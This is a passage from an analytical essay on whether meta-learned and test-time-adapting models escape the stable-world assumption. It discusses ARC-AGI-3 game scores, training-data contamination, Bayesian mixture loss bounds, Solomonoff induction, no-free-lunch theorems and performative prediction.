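These results are consistent with the large gains on ARC puzzles, which were very unlike the model's original training, but they do not fully explain those gains. Akyürek's team took many steps with a much larger model and had only a handful of original examples per puzzle. The best step size depends on A, which a user would not know, and a poor choice could worsen performance on a familiar task, as may have happened with the true-or-false expressions.

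Gozeten and colleagues also tried test-time training on TabPFN, a model for tables of data. With 200 rows in its context, the updated model almost matched the original model with 1,000 rows. The updates had also used 1,000 rows, so the method saved computation at prediction time but did not reduce the total data needed.

### Games without instructions

By 2026, the leading models no longer needed separate weight updates for each puzzle. They wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, which added to their context while their weights stayed fixed. Scores rose quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from March 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, had verified a top score of 37.6% for commercial models by December 2025, and in November 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%.

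*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions do not matter. Most people who solve a game do so within minutes.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level,

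score = (human baseline / player's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above full marks. A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, completing only the first one as efficiently as the baseline would earn about 5%, so a score below 1% means that a model made almost no progress.

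| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the standard scores for September, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported those for November. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative setup for OpenAI's models preserves their hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize does not name the setup behind each score in its overall results table, but Fable's 97.7% presumably comes from a setup similar to the alternative one.

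People can solve every game in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

### Better adaptation or more familiar tests

The leading models may have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules, or their training may have come to include enough similar puzzles and games that the tests were no longer unfamiliar.

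For the grid puzzles, *ARC-AGI-3* argues for the second explanation. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it gives less protection if training has covered nearly every kind of puzzle. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning used the number code for colours in ARC files (3 is green, 6 is magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material. It doesn't show how much that material helped, since the public puzzles and discussions of them are widely available online.

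The foundation therefore made the secret games different from the public ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the foundation's own competition. To check that two games were distinct, the designers looked for a single program that solved both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

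But the games have been public since March 2026, so developers could have trained their models on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize does not describe GPT-6 Astra's training data in its analysis, so outsiders cannot rule out that it was trained this way.

Comparing public and secret scores should help, but ARC Prize has been inconsistent about which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the secret games as much harder, while ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Either greater difficulty or less exposure in training could explain the lower score.

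There is better evidence that the models adapt as they play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games under two setups. The official setup at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The weights were the same, so the difference came from what the model had in its context.

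GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern even with its reasoning setting at "none", scoring 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the one adapted to OpenAI's models. These results are hard to explain if the models had memorised solutions, but they are compatible with training on similar games, because a model trained that way would still need to remember what it had discovered about the current game.

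Efficiency is limited as evidence in the same way. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That rules out blind trial and error, but a player who already knows what such games tend to be like also needs fewer experiments, just as the regression networks trained on a narrow range of rules needed fewer examples within that range. Counting actions also leaves out computation. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 per game, while human testers received roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

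Results on fresh games would be more informative, but few exist. *DiG-bench* (2026) introduced five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, and people were no more efficient. A preview version of the same model had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. Much of the original difficulty may therefore have come from reading the grids or keeping track of the game rather than discovering the rules. If so, part of the rise in scores since March reflects better perception and memory. Because the text games follow the logic of existing games, success on them is weak evidence that a model can discover unfamiliar kinds of rules.

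OpenAI also cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. This is a single example, and the sequel may have a lot in common with the original game, which players have discussed online for years.

Other models' scores suggest that skill at one ARC test does not automatically carry over to the next. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in setup could account for some of this gap. The rest might come from training on games, or from general practice at long tasks in which a model acts and observes the results.

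Both explanations are probably partly right, and they matter for different steps of the reply to Gigerenzer. If training included many similar games, the results support steps 1 to 3, the claim that a model that practises on varied tasks can learn a general procedure for working out new ones. Step 4 requires success on kinds of games that training did not cover, and the evidence for that is still weak. New secret games with unfamiliar mechanics and no public examples would test step 4 much better.

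### New rules that stay the same

These tests measure adaptation to something new more than to change. In a grid puzzle, one rule applies to every example. The games' mechanics and goals are "deterministic" and "closed-ended", according to ARC Prize, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the preview games as introducing new mechanics at each level, and *VISTA* (2026) adds that the levels of a game share underlying mechanics. A player mostly has to add to what it already knows. In one maze game, for example, GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, which remained useful after it added others for combat and moving guards.

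Old evidence is therefore rarely misleading, and a player that never discards a correct observation can do well. The same was true of the tasks for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

A small modification would turn one of these games into a test of how well a player adapts when the rules change. Suppose a key moves a block to the left for three levels and then, without warning, starts moving it to the right. The player would have to notice the reversal, stop relying on what it had learned about that key and work out which of the other rules still held. A designer could vary how often such reversals happened and count the actions a model wasted after each one.

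In Gigerenzer's terms, the games are stable but poorly defined, unlike the switching coin, which was unstable but well defined. The player starts without knowing the rules, the goal or even the list of possibilities. High scores are evidence that a complex learned model can cope with a poorly defined world, provided that the rules don't change.

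## Does meta-learning remove the stable-world assumption or move it?

Most of the networks that coped well with change had practised on similar changes. A defender of the stable-world principle can therefore object that they still need stability, one level up:

1. A meta-learned network adapts well only to tasks and changes like those in its task distribution.
2. It will therefore keep adapting well only if new tasks keep coming from that distribution.
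3. So the task distribution must be stable, even if no single task is.

On this view, meta-learning only moves the assumption of stability from the world to the distribution of worlds.

A classic theory of meta-learning makes this assumption. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) describes an environment as a probability distribution Q over tasks. In a handwriting environment, for example, one task is telling "A" from all other characters, and another is telling "B" from the rest. The learner draws many tasks from Q, with some examples of each, and looks for a set of candidate rules that contains a good rule for every task. Baxter proves that with enough tasks and examples, a set that works well on the training tasks will very probably work well, on average, on new tasks from Q.

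The theorem holds for any Q, however varied its tasks, but the new tasks must come from the same Q as the old ones. Even then, Baxter notes, performance on some tasks may be very bad. If the average error is 1%, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 10%.

### The cost of an unlikely world

The Bayesian mixture has a stronger guarantee, which covers each task separately. Let w be the probability of a task τ in the task distribution. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w × τ(x), so ξ(x) ≥ w × τ(x). Taking logarithms gives

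−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ τ(x) + log₂(1/w).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on the sequence x, and −log₂ τ(x) is the loss of a predictor given the task from the start. The extra loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a task with a weight of one in a million, that is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. Over 10,000 flips, it averages at most 0.002 bits per flip.

A predictor can know the task without knowing when changes will happen. If the task is to predict a coin whose bias switches at random about once every 100 flips, even a predictor that knows this has to detect each switch. A predictor that mixes ten equally likely switching rates, including the true one, loses at most about 3.3 bits more in total.

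For a process outside the support, w is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Suppose a learner assigns zero probability to a coin's bias changing, but the coin lands heads 90% of the time in the first half of the sequence and 10% in the second. The best fixed prediction is 50%, which loses 1 bit per flip, while a predictor that knew the process would lose 0.47 bits. The learner therefore loses about 0.53 bits more per flip than that predictor, plus a little because it has to learn the 50%. The table compares this extra loss with the maximum extra loss for a mixture that gives this exact process a probability of one in a million.

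| Flips in each half | Extra loss if change has zero probability | Maximum extra loss if this process has probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 106 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | about 1,060 bits | 20 bits |
| 10,000 | about 10,600 bits | 20 bits |

The mixture can also recover quickly. If its only alternative is a coin that stays at 90% heads, each flip after the change provides about 2.5 bits of evidence on average, so it needs about eight flips to overcome odds of a million to one. But it predicts badly during those flips, so a low total loss is not enough if those flips matter most.

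A similar calculation gives the cost of training on the wrong task distribution. If tasks in use come from w′ instead of w, the training mixture's average extra loss per sequence, compared with the mixture for w′, is at most

D(w′‖w) = Σ w′(τ) log₂(w′(τ)/w(τ)).

The extra loss is at most the KL divergence between the task distributions in use and in training. Suppose 1% of the coins change in training but half change in use, and each group is otherwise the same as before. The extra loss is then at most 2.3 bits per sequence. If no coins change in training, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The actual loss over a short sequence may still be modest if some training task resembles the missing one.

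Step 2 of the objection is therefore too strong for an ideal learner. The task distribution can change a great deal with little loss in performance, provided that training gave every task some probability. Covering the possible tasks in this way is a weaker requirement than stability.

### Trained networks and rare tasks

A trained network only approximates the mixture, and its average error can be small even when its error on a rare task is large. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a network whose average training loss is η bits per sequence above the minimum. They prove that its extra loss on a task of probability w can be as high as η/w, apart from constant factors. With η = 0.001 and w = one in a million, that is about 1,000 bits, compared with at most about 20 for the exact mixture.

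The reason is that training weights each task by its probability, so 1,000 extra bits of loss on a one-in-a-million task raise the average by only 0.001 bits. In the paper's worst case, a sequence begins like one from a rare task, and the network then guesses at random for a long time. Correcting this would barely lower the average loss. The network that failed on rare wave frequencies may be a milder example, since its training distribution included those waves.

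Li and Teng also consider tasks that become more common after training. If no task becomes more than C times as common, the extra loss is at most about 1.6 × (log₂ C + Cη) bits per sequence. Only the logarithm matters for an exact mixture, but a real network also has the second term, which grows in proportion to C, so stable task frequencies matter more for the network.

Designers can reduce this risk by training the network on rare tasks more often. In the example with η = 0.001, raising one task's share of training from one in a million to 1% lowers the guaranteed maximum from about 1,600 bits to about 11, if the network gets as close to its new optimum as it did to the old one. But designers must know in advance which rare tasks will matter, and Gigerenzer says people cannot know this under uncertainty.

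### Whether patterns of change are more stable

One reply to the objection is that the distribution of tasks may be more stable than any one task. New strains of flu appear every year, but infections still spread through contact between people. Baxter and Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others. This worked because both sets followed the same writing conventions.

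This is plausible in many fields, but it has to be true of the particular field, and there is much less evidence about patterns of change than about individual worlds. A record of 10,000 daily sales figures with three abrupt breaks contains only three examples of a break, so an estimate of how often breaks happen has a typical error of more than half its own size. Baxter's theorem has a similar limitation, because it requires at least 25,600 tasks to guarantee that the error on new tasks is within five percentage points of the training error. Gigerenzer's warning about flexible models and small samples therefore also applies to learning patterns of change.

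Designers can simulate as many breaks as a network needs, but the network then learns from their beliefs about breaks in place of the missing evidence, as it does with hand-written priors for tabular data.

If the task distribution itself might change, a designer can add another level, a distribution over task distributions. Suppose that 1% of coins change in distribution A and 99% in distribution B, and that A and B are equally likely. For a single coin, this is the same as one distribution in which half the coins change. The extra level helps when several coins come from the same distribution. After one coin that clearly changed, the probability of B rises from 50% to 99%, and the probability that the next coin will also change rises from 50% to 98%.

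Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves a similar result for mixtures that cover every process a computer can simulate. A mixture of such mixtures is itself one of them. So however many levels are added, the assumptions reduce to one list of possible worlds and their weights, which someone still has to choose.

### A prior over every program

Such a broad mixture is the most ambitious reply to the objection. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each process a weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it. The programs can use random numbers, so the mixture includes coins that change without notice. By the earlier bound, not knowing the program adds at most about K bits to the total prediction loss. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that averages 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

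In theory, a prior over programs comes close to removing the stable-world assumption, because a program can include rules for changing its own behaviour, and rules for changing those rules. The learner also does not need a list of possible states, which answers part of Gigerenzer's claim that no probability distribution is meaningful when the list is incomplete. The learner still assumes that some program generates the data.

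But no computer can calculate this mixture's exact predictions, and *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why no computable method can fully replace it. The proof adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing the outcome to which it gives a probability of 50% or less. The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol, but a program that contains a copy of the predictor can predict the sequence perfectly.

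For plain counting with the KT correction, this sequence is very simple if ties go to heads. The first flip is heads. KT then gives heads a probability of 75%, so the next flip is tails. The counts are now equal, so the following flip is heads again. The flips alternate forever, and plain counting never learns the pattern. Such a sequence also exists for a transformer, though it would be far more complicated.

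The choice of programming language also matters, because it determines which programs are short. Sterkenburg argues that calling a method an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal is not very informative, since any computable method approximates it under some choice of language and limits on computation. A real predictor still favours some worlds over others, and it is more useful to ask which ones.

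Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the output of random programs. They used a simple language with seven instructions, ran each program for at most 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Larger networks predicted new programs' output better. All the networks had a lower loss than a rough benchmark calculated from the programs themselves, which the networks never saw.

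The team then tested these networks on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers transferred best, but their accuracy rose only slightly. They also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. In a separate experiment, large networks matched the optimal predictor for sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols before it, but those networks had trained on such sequences.

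A broad prior therefore adds few bits to the ideal predictor's loss but takes a lot of training to learn. Each network saw about 64 million sequences, so any program with a probability below about 2⁻²⁶ would probably never appear. The ideal mixture would incur only 100 bits of extra loss on a program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but the network would have to generalise to it from other programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that random programs rarely resemble the tasks people care about, and suggest mixing the programs' output with existing data sets.

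### Generalisation and retraining

Networks sometimes succeed on tasks that had zero probability in training, as with the regression rules from the untrained part of the sphere, so step 1 of the objection is not always true. But success depended on wide coverage in training and usually did not extend to new kinds of function.

Something other than the task distribution must have favoured the right extension, probably the network's design or the way training adjusts its weights. Sterkenburg discusses evidence that networks with random weights tend to compute functions with short descriptions. This preference helps if the new world extends the old ones in a simple way, and that is another assumption about the world.

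Developers can also retrain a model when conditions change. Li and Teng analyse retraining on a mixture of new and old tasks, where new tasks make up a share s. Up to a constant factor, the extra loss is at most log₂(1/s) + η/s for the new tasks and log₂(1/(1 − s)) + η/(1 − s) for the old. With s = 10% and η = 0.1, these bounds are 4.3 bits for the new tasks and 0.3 bits for the old. With equal shares, both are 1.2 bits.

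If developers retrain the model, the task distribution has to stay the same only long enough for them to notice a change, collect examples and train on them. Retraining cannot help with the first cases of a new kind of fraud, when adaptation would be most valuable. Periodically resetting the model to its original weights needs no new examples, but it assumes that those weights are still a good starting point.

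### No free lunch

The mathematical version of the objection applies to every learning method. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved "no-free-lunch" theorems, which Wolpert took to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the theorems with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on previous days.

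Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any fixed rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, the rule "same as yesterday", its opposite and a trained transformer all therefore have a 50% error rate.

This average gives every history equal weight, which is equivalent to assuming that each morning's oatmeal is an independent fair coin flip. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so no method does well. Wolpert replied that other distributions favour one algorithm as often as another, so the algorithms tie again when averaged over distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average also assumes equal weights, applied to distributions instead of histories, with no better justification.

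Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any method that uses only data will fail in some situation where another method would succeed. But many standard methods also take a model that expresses the user's assumptions, and their guarantees are relative to that model. For example, suppose the model is a set of 1,000 candidate rules, and someone picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on 1,000 examples. If the examples are independent draws from one unchanging process, the chosen rule's expected error is within about six percentage points of the best candidate's, whatever that process is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that such results do not extend far beyond stationary data.

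Meta-learning fits this account if we treat the task distribution as the model. Developers supply it during training, and the finished network takes only data. Its guarantee is then relative to the task distribution, as the objection says, but the same is true of any method with a guarantee. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald warn that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning, where the network's design also contributes assumptions.)

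They also cite the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused David Hume of confusing the claim that every inference from experience needs some assumption with the claim that all such inferences need the same assumption. The objection to meta-learning can lead to a similar confusion. Assuming that a coin's bias never changes is very different from assuming that its changes resemble some of those in training, even if both count as assumptions of stability.

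### Whether simple rules assume less

Heuristics also need to match their environment, as Gigerenzer's idea of ecological rationality implies. For example, relying on the latest observation failed completely on the Venice photographs. So a defender of heuristics cannot reject meta-learning merely because it makes assumptions.

The better reply is that simple rules assume less. A recency-weighted average with λ = 0.9 can respond to a large switch in a coin's bias within a few flips, without information about the timing or size of changes. A network trained on the wrong kind of change might make wrong predictions with high confidence.

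But the fixed λ that makes this rule robust to change can also make its predictions worse when nothing changes. On a fair coin, the rule loses about 0.04 bits per flip to chance fluctuations in its estimate, or roughly 400 bits over 10,000 flips. KT's expected loss from having to learn the bias is only about 6 bits over the same 10,000 flips.

A forecaster can combine the two approaches. The log₂(1/w) bound also applies to a mixture of predictors, and Sterkenburg stresses that it holds on every sequence, whether or not any of the predictors is correct. If a forecaster gives a network and a simple rule equal starting weights and updates them by Bayes' rule, the mixture's total log loss is at most 1 bit more than that of the better predictor, even in an environment that nobody anticipated during training.

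Here too, the bound limits the total loss but not how long the combination takes to switch predictors. If the network leads the simple rule by 100 bits before an unfamiliar change, and then loses half a bit more per flip than the rule does, the combination will keep favouring the network for about 200 flips. A mixture that allowed the best predictor to change, as PTW allows a coin's bias to change, could switch sooner.

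### Worlds that react to predictions

All the guarantees about unseen tasks assume that the predictor does not affect which task it faces. But predictions often influence what they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data caused by putting a model into use. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which changes the borrower's finances. The paper also cites evidence that price predictions by the property company Zillow affect home sale prices.

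The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect made reliable economic forecasts impossible, because an influential forecast would change the economy it described. Others replied that forecasters can take the effect of their own forecasts into account. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, if outcomes depend continuously on predictions, there is at least one forecast that will come true.

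Suppose an app predicts a delay of p minutes on a main road, and drivers respond so that the actual delay is 30 − p. A forecast of 20 minutes keeps drivers away, and the delay is only 10. If the app then predicts the latest observed delay, 10, the actual delay is 20, and its forecasts alternate between 20 and 10 forever. Only a forecast of 15 comes true. A recency-weighted average with λ = 0.5 reaches 15 in one step by averaging 20 and 10.

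A forecast that comes true may still be of little use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that it is always possible to find calibrated predictions, meaning, for example, that events given a 50% chance happen half the time. But in some cases these predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Retraining is also less reliable in a reactive world. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change the data used to train its successor. If the bank's higher interest rate causes a default, the new data will seem to confirm that the borrower was risky.

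Developers can train a network in environments that react to its actions, as Wang and colleagues did with options that gave rewards more often after the agent neglected them. The network then depends on the world reacting much as it did in training. This assumption is plausible for drivers avoiding a traffic jam but much less so for opponents who deliberately look for weaknesses. A thief who can test small payments against a bank's fraud model can search for ones it classifies as safe, much as Putnam's sequence always takes the outcome to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A simple rule would not solve this problem, because a thief could work it out even more easily.
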